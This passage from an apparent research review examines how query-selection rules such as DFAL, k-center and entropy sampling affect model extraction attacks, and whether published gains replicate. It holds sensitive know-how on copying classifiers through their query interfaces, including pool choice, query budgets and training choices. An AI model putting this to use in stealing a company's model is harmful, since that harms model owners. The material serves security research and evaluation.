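A second objection is that the attacker gains little if a copy trained on the target's answers is no better than one trained on true labels. The target is then only a "labelling oracle", as Shafran and colleagues put it, and the attacker could pay human labellers instead. But unlabelled images can be cheap where labels are expensive. Shafran and colleagues treat collecting CIFAR-10-like photographs as practically free, and accept that there may be no cheaper source of labels for medical data than the target. They also judged success by accuracy, but an attacker who wants the copy to agree with the target cannot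 substitute true labels for the target's answers.

The argument therefore convincingly explains why reported results vary so much, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the threat. It also does not show how much a selection rule improves extraction within a given pool.

### Does selection matter more when the pool is poor?

A poor pool gives a selection rule more useless inputs to avoid, but also fewer good ones to find. A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that each input is either useful or useless, the pool holds 100,000 inputs and the attacker can send 10,000 queries:

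| Useful share of pool | Useful inputs found at random | Found by a perfect rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10 |

Real selection rules are far from perfect, but a perfect one would improve most on random querying when the pool has just enough useful inputs to fill the query budget. It would add little when almost all or almost none of the inputs are useful.

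Two targets in Pal and colleagues' preprint fit this model. On Fashion-MNIST, 30,000 random ImageNet queries gave 71.57% agreement, and querying the whole pool of 100,000 gave 84.17%. DFAL followed by k-center reached 83.38% with 30,000 queries, closing 94% of the gap between random querying and the full pool. On CIFAR-10, with the same pool and budget, it closed only 32%. One explanation is that a modest number of the ImageNet photographs were useful for copying the Fashion-MNIST classifier and DFAL with k-center found most of them, while photographs useful for CIFAR-10 were common enough that random querying also found many. The closed-world results in Knockoff Nets have a similar explanation, since the adaptive policy gained most when the target's own images made up a small part of a huge pool.

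Oliynyk and colleagues varied the pool and the query method together. Subtracting their random results from their results with query optimisation gives these gains in agreement, in percentage points, for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch:

| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 4.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 5.15 |
| 20,000 | 0.49 | 1.17 | 2.60 |

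The gains average about 0.9 points on each of the real pools and 3.6 on generated images. Selection alone would probably gain less. On generated images, each optimised score is the best of three methods, two of which also send altered images. Oliynyk and colleagues do not specify which method produced the scores for the real pools.

The generated images belong to the right classes but are repetitive, whereas ImageNet's weakness is its irrelevant photographs. After 1,000 random queries, the copy already predicted the target's answer for 91% of held-back generated images, compared with 68% for CINIC-10, so another random query was much less likely to return an answer the copy would have got wrong. Choosing images that are unusual or that the copy is uncertain about can avoid much of this repetition. Irrelevant photographs are harder to avoid because they often meet the same criteria.

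Small gains on a good pool can still save many queries. At 10,000 queries, the 0.92-point gain on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 40% fewer queries, because random querying was improving slowly by then. The 1.26-point gain on CINIC-10 corresponds to about 31% fewer.

Results from other comparisons are inconsistent. In Shukla's thesis, k-center gained more on CIFAR-10 with a pool from the task itself than with ImageNet, and the reverse was true on Fashion-MNIST. When Karmakar and Basu copied a linear MNIST classifier, entropy sampling beat random querying by 2.5 points with a pool of handwritten letters and by 9.9 with CIFAR-10 photographs. K-center beat random querying by 0.7 points with the letters but trailed it by 12.9 with the photographs. The best rule for one pool can be a bad choice for another, and an attacker may not be able to tell which rule suits a pool from the score on held-back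 data.

Even where selection helped most, it did not make up for a worse pool. With 10,000 generated images, the best optimised attack reached 78.55% agreement, six percentage points below random querying from CINIC-10. An attacker who can get a better pool should usually do that before optimising selection. If the only available pool is large and mostly irrelevant, a relevance filter like MeaeQ's can remove much of it before the first query.

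## Whether the gains replicate

Many of the gains described so far come from researchers testing their own selection rules, often in a single run. In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues independently re-ran DFAL followed by k-center, which they chose because it had performed well on images in ActiveThief. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned hard labels: a small network called SimpleNet, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and one that started from ImageNet weights. They selected queries from a pool of 45,000 generated images of the ten classes and used a pretrained ResNet-18 as the substitute model.

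To save computing time, they used the shorter DFAL shortlist and the divided pool described earlier. The shorter list gives DFAL more influence over the batch and k-center less. Dividing the pool makes the selection less strict, because each image is compared only with the others in its own part.

Each cell gives percent agreement on real CIFAR-10 test images, first for random querying and then for the selection rule. The last column gives the average gain in percentage points across the three targets.

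| Queries | SimpleNet | ResNet-34, from scratch | ResNet-34, pretrained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65.86 / 64.09 | 66.32 / 68.24 | 67.10 / 68.18 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 70.55 / 70.39 | 69.52 / 72.66 | 72.14 / 69.99 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 72.86 / 76.14 | 73.40 / 78.55 | 70.63 / 75.61 | 4.47 |
| 20,000 | 76.42 / 77.65 | 76.19 / 78.79 | 69.16 / 73.62 | 2.76 |
| 45,000 (whole pool) | 78.78 / – | 77.28 / – | 74.00 / – | – |

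At the two smaller budgets, the average gain is close to zero because gains and losses cancel. With 5,000 queries, the rule gained 3.14 points on one ResNet-34 and lost 2.15 on the other. At 10,000 and 20,000 queries, it gained on all three targets. ActiveThief's own version, which chose from ImageNet photographs, had lost 2.23 points on CIFAR-10 at 10,000 queries and gained 2.09 at 20,000. The two teams therefore got opposite results at 10,000 queries, but both found a gain at 20,000.

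Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that selection starts to help at about 10,000 queries. They suggest that with fewer, the seed set may be too small to train a substitute model that can identify which images are useful to query.

The size of the pool probably explains why the gain shrinks again at 20,000. An attacker who sends all 45,000 images gets the same training set under any rule. Two random draws of 20,000 would already share about 44% of their images, so a selected set can't differ much from a random one. The gain might not have shrunk with a larger pool, and an attacker who generates images can always enlarge the pool.

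### How much of the gain comes from a weak baseline

With random querying, agreement with the pretrained target strangely falls by three points between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, then recovers with the whole pool of 45,000. The choice of test images can't explain the drop, because the test set has 10,000 images, which keeps the standard error of each figure below half a point. Either some of the draws or training runs were unlucky, or the extra generated images made the copy worse at recognising real photographs. The recovery with the whole pool counts against the second explanation.

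If random querying had instead improved steadily with the logarithm of the number of queries between 5,000 and 45,000, it would have reached about 72.7% at 10,000 queries and 73.3% at 20,000. The rule's gains on this target would then be 2.9 and 0.3 points instead of 4.98 and 4.46, and its average gains over the three targets would be 3.8 and 1.4 points. The 5,000-query baseline may also have been high by chance, in which case most of the rule's loss at that budget would disappear. The gain at 10,000 queries looks more reliable than the others because the random-querying curves for SimpleNet and the other ResNet-34 are smooth there.

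Another attack in the same experiments gives a rough idea of the noise. After the seed set, it draws images at random and uses half of the remaining queries on copies of them altered by DeepFool. With 10,000 queries, this attack scored 3.79 points below the random baseline on SimpleNet and 2.84 above it on the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. There is no obvious reason why the altered copies would help against one target and not the other, though they may. Differences of a few points can apparently arise even when an attack picks its images at random, and each figure seems to come from a single run.

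On both ResNet-34 targets, the copy trained on 10,000 selected images beat the copy trained on the whole pool, which contains those same images. Some of the generated images may be so alike that training on all of them makes the copy overfit, and selection may help by filtering them out. In that case agreement should drop back towards the whole-pool figure as the budget grows. It did so on the pretrained target (75.61%, 73.62%, 74.00%) and more or less on the one trained from scratch (78.55%, 78.79%, 77.28%), but on SimpleNet it kept rising. Training variance explains the results about as well, since the leads over the whole pool are only 1.6 and 1.3 points. Retraining each copy several times on the same images would separate the two explanations.

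The reported query savings are very large, but they leave out queries that a real attacker would have to make. Random querying needs about 19,200 queries to match 10,000 selected ones on SimpleNet, a saving of 48%. On the other two targets it never catches up, so the saving is at least 78%, compared with a median of 18% for k-center in ActiveThief. The attacker also needs the target model's outputs for 5,000 validation images, and counting those lowers the savings to 38% and at least 70%. Oliynyk and colleagues also tuned the seed size and the number of rounds, two settings that random querying doesn't have. An attacker who reran the loop to tune them would send partly different queries each time, and a few reruns could use up much of the pool.

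### Other re-implementations

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, rebuilt several extraction attacks to test a defence, including attacks that used entropy, margin, greedy k-center and DeepFool selection. The query pools came from the target's own task, and the substitute models started from random weights. The results for selection were mixed. Margin sampling reached high accuracy with fewer queries than entropy sampling, but on Fashion-MNIST random querying could give a more accurate copy than the simple selection rules. Querying the inputs with the *lowest* entropy made copies worse than random querying in most cases, so entropy scores contain some information about which inputs are useful.

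Even this comparison may have favoured selection. Dziedzic and colleagues trained the copy again after each batch of queries when they used a selection rule, but only once, at the end, when they queried at random. In their entropy attack on MNIST, for example, they trained it for 50 passes over the data after every 1,000 queries. They don't say whether the copy kept its weights from one round to the next. If it did, then by 10,000 queries it had processed 5.5 times as many examples as the copy trained on random queries.

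They also found that selection had a negligible effect on accuracy when combined with semi-supervised training. The training method had a very large effect. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 random queries with semi-supervised training gave 92.2% agreement, while 9,000 with ordinary training gave 66.0%. The two copies had different architectures, but an attacker with suitable unlabelled images would clearly do better to change the training method first.

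The adaptive policy from Knockoff Nets did far worse than random querying in their hands:

| Target | Pool | Queries | Random agreement | Adaptive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ImageNet | 10,000 | 99.0 | 90.0 |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 24,000 | 92.5 | 44.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | 64.2 | 32.3 |

Shafran and colleagues rebuilt the same policy and got results close to the original ones. The policy may have failed here because it settled on a few categories and left the copy with hardly any examples of most classes. The substitute models also lacked the pretrained weights that Orekondy and colleagues used. A 48-point loss on house numbers is so large that an implementation error is a real possibility too, so these figures are not a reliable measure of the policy. They do show that a complicated attack is hard to rebuild from its published description.

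Schmidl's (2021) master's thesis at Radboud University, *Approximating Black-Box Deep Neural Networks using Active Learning as a Proxy Measurement*, comes closer to ActiveThief's design. Schmidl compared random querying with the same four rules on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The targets had five different architectures and the substitute was always a VGG16, so the two networks usually did not match. ActiveThief had tested mismatched networks only in attacks that queried the whole pool.

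Schmidl concludes that DFAL followed by k-center copies a network efficiently, but only if the target is highly accurate. This fits a later finding by Oliynyk and colleagues that copies rarely reproduce a target's mistakes. An inaccurate target should therefore limit how closely a copy can match it, whether the queries are random or selected.

### Selection on ordinary labelled data

Research on active learning in general has had similar trouble. In *Budgeted Subset Selection with a Transferable Learned Value Model*, Lejeune Herman, Suykens and Goos (2026) cite several earlier studies, including Lüth et al. (2023), which found that no rule is strongest on every task and that the ranking changes with the budget and the dataset. Their own ImageNet experiments, published in November 2026, illustrate this well.

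A frozen network, trained without labels, converted each image into features, and a linear classifier was trained on the features of the labelled images. The pool had 100 images in each of 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over budgets of two to ten labels per class, with 20 runs for each method. TypiClust groups the pool into clusters and selects a typical image from each for labelling.

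| Selection | Accuracy | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|
| TypiClust | 63.11 | 4.30 |
| Random, with equal numbers per class | 62.41 | 3.60 |
| Margin | 59.06 | 0.25 |
| Random | 58.81 | – |
| Least confidence | 55.22 | −3.59 |
| K-center | 54.71 | −4.10 |
| Entropy | 53.56 | −5.25 |

Entropy, least confidence and k-center did worse than random selection at every budget tested on this pool. The 95% intervals extend only 0.1 to 0.2 points either side of the measured differences, so chance can't explain the result. Lejeune Herman and colleagues ran these rules as competitors to their own method, which beat random selection by 6.07 points, but that gave them no obvious reason to handicap k-center relative to random selection.

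The second row of the table is for a class-balanced draw, which nobody could make in practice because it requires knowing every label in advance. Balancing the classes alone gained 3.6 points. A rule that favours some classes over others can therefore lose a lot at these budgets, even if each of its choices is informative.

The ranking of the methods changed with the number of labels. On a pool of about 640,000 images, margin sampling was the best existing method at 100 and 200 labels per class, and least confidence was the best at 300, although the leading methods were very close at that point. When the task was to tell two handwritten digits apart, margin sampling was the worst of all the methods at 20 labels but the best existing method from 30 onwards.

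Comparing these budgets with those of extraction attacks makes more sense per class than in total. Ten labels per class on ImageNet is 10,000 labels, the same as ActiveThief's smallest budget. But 10,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier give an average of 1,000 answers per class, and 30,000 queries to a classifier of 200 bird species give 150. Most of the image attacks in this literature are therefore in the range where uncertainty rules are competitive on ordinary data. The comparison is inexact because an answer about an irrelevant photograph probably improves the copy less than a true label does. Text attacks like MeaeQ, with as few as 60 queries per class, are closer to the range where uncertainty rules tend to fail.

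### Why small budgets can reverse the ranking

Part of the explanation is that uncertainty is not the same thing as usefulness. Suppose a substitute model with two classes gives an input a probability *p* of belonging to class 1. If the answer is class 1, training raises the score for that class in proportion to 1 − *p*, and if the answer is class 2, training lowers it in proportion to *p*. Over many such inputs, if the substitute's probabilities are right, the average change is

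*p*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)*p* = 0

The changes cancel even at *p* = 0.5, where the substitute is least certain. An answer helps on average only where the substitute's probabilities are wrong, and the substitute alone can't be used to determine where that is. Lejeune Herman and colleagues prove a result of this kind for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Uncertainty is still a rough guide, because uncertain predictions are wrong more often than confident ones, but it is unreliable when the substitute has been trained on only a few labels.

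Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, study the effect of a poor first model in a case simple enough to solve. The pool contains *n* random points in *d* dimensions, and a flat boundary separates the two classes. The learner can label a share γ of the pool. It first labels a random share ψ of the pool, the seed set, and trains a linear classifier on those points. It then labels the points closest to that classifier's boundary until it reaches γ, and trains a second classifier on all the labeled points. Setting ψ = γ gives random querying.

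Cui and Lu derive the final error in the limit where *n* and *d* grow at a fixed ratio. The error is high when the seed set is very small, because the first classifier is poor and selects uninformative points. It is also high when the seed set takes up nearly the whole budget, because few labels remain for the informative points that a good classifier could now identify. The best split lies in between and depends on the budget. Most splits, but not all, beat random querying.

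The error also peaks between these extremes, where the seed set has about as many points as there are dimensions. For a pool of 8,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the peak is at about 1,000 seed points. The first classifier then has just enough freedom to fit its labels exactly, so it overfits and selects points in a biased way. A slightly larger seed set can therefore give a worse result. Cui and Lu confirmed the basic trade-off on chest X-rays, where the error over 100 trials was lowest for a seed set of intermediate size. ActiveThief used 10% of the budget for the seed set in every task, and a fixed share could suit one target but make the rule less effective on another.

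Earlier theoretical work suggested a simpler rule for small budgets: label easy examples far from the boundary instead of hard ones close to it. Cui and Lu show that this rule depends on having a good first model whose labels don't count toward the budget. In an example with as many pool points as dimensions, easy examples did better when the learner started with the true boundary, but hard examples did better at every split shown when the seed labels came out of the same budget. A first model trained on few labels may point in the wrong direction, and adding the examples it is most confident about reinforces the mistake.

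TypiClust's success on ImageNet doesn't contradict this, because TypiClust finds typical images using features from an already trained network rather than relying on a half-trained classifier to identify easy examples. It therefore needs no labels to guide its selection. An attacker can download the same kind of network, which probably explains why the attacks that clustered a pool before querying it, MeaeQ on text and the attack by Podhajski and colleagues on graphs, did well with query budgets of a few hundred.

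### What carries over when a model gives the labels

The problem of the poor first model applies fully to extraction, because an attacker also has to use queries to label the seed set. The theory also fits an undefended target model quite well because Cui and Lu assume that the same input always gets the same label, which is truer of a classifier than of a person. But they assume a flat decision boundary and hard labels, so the theory can't predict how selection behaves against a deep network that returns probabilities.

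McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies, many of them about training classifiers to recognise species in recordings and photographs. They note that active learning often selects ambiguous examples, such as a faint call or a half-hidden animal, which take an expert longer to label. Needing fewer labels therefore doesn't necessarily mean less work. This disadvantage doesn't apply to extraction, because a service that charges per query charges the same for a blurred image as for a clear one.

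The size of the gains and losses on ordinary data should not carry over to extraction, because the pool there nearly always comes from the same task as the test set. The clearest example is k-center, which did badly on ImageNet but gained about eight points over random querying against a bird species classifier in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The versions of k-center may also differ, since Lejeune Herman and colleagues followed the original publication, which compares features, rather than Pal and colleagues, who compare predicted probabilities. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence against k-center as extraction attacks have used it. It is stronger evidence against entropy sampling at small budgets, because entropy is calculated the same way in both settings.

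Validation works the same way regardless of where the labels come from. McEwen and colleagues point out that a selection rule picks examples because they are unusual, so those examples can't replace a random sample for measuring accuracy. A copy tested on inputs chosen for their uncertainty will look less accurate than it is. An attacker who wants to know when to stop, or which settings to use, has to set aside some queries for a separate random sample.

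### What a fair comparison needs

The problems in these experiments suggest what a convincing test of a selection rule would include:

- Repeated runs of random querying with a new draw each time, and as many runs of each rule. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a two-point gain needs about five runs of each method to stand clear of the noise, and a one-point gain needs about 18. Using the same seed set and starting weights for the rule and its baseline should reduce these numbers, and Lejeune Herman and colleagues compared their methods in this paired way.
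- The same tuning effort and training schedule for both. If the rule's copy continues training from round to round, so should the random one.
- Results at many budgets, from the seed set up to the point where random querying levels off, so that readers can work out query savings. The pool should also be much larger than the largest budget, or the gain will shrink simply because the images run out.
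- The same pool, type of answer, substitute architecture and starting weights for every method.
- A count of every answer the attacker uses, including those for validation and tuning.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend in their evaluation guidelines that researchers compare attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge, test any query optimisation against the same attack without it, report both accuracy and agreement, and ideally count validation queries in the budget. The last recommendation is stricter than what they did in their own re-run.

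The guidelines sort attacks into 24 categories by the attacker's data, the type of answer and whether the two architectures match. A quarter of the categories are empty, and the largest contains at most 11 of the 47 papers on image classifiers, so most published results are not comparable even by this standard. The scheme leaves out starting weights because 29 of the papers don't mention whether the substitute model was pretrained. Two attacks in the same category can therefore still differ in their starting weights, which often matter more than how the queries are selected.

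The recommendations for running experiments also don't include repeated runs. A researcher could follow all of them, train each copy once and report a gain that disappears when the experiment is repeated. This is the most serious omission for comparisons between selection rules, because many of the gains are about as large as the differences between runs. The gaps are more basic in biodiversity research, where McEwen and colleagues found that studies often lacked a random baseline and almost never counted the labels needed for validation.

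Oliynyk and colleagues also encourage researchers to publish negative results, which would help here. Dziedzic and colleagues give one sentence in the description of their experiments to the finding that selection made a negligible difference with semi-supervised training, and the result for Fashion-MNIST is in a figure caption in an appendix. A reader looking for evidence on selection rules could easily miss both, while a paper that proposes a new rule puts its gains in the abstract.

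The guidelines also recommend trying attacks on commercial services, but they list several obstacles. Copying a company's model raises ethical problems, and the company may hide the details of the task, so that an experimenter can't measure the copy's accuracy on it. The provider may also change the model without notice. This is a bigger problem for selection than for random querying, because selection requires the attacker to wait for answers and retrain between rounds, while the attacker can send random queries all at once. If the model changed halfway through, the selection rule would learn from two different models. The commercial test in Knockoff Nets used only random querying, so it doesn't show how selection compares.
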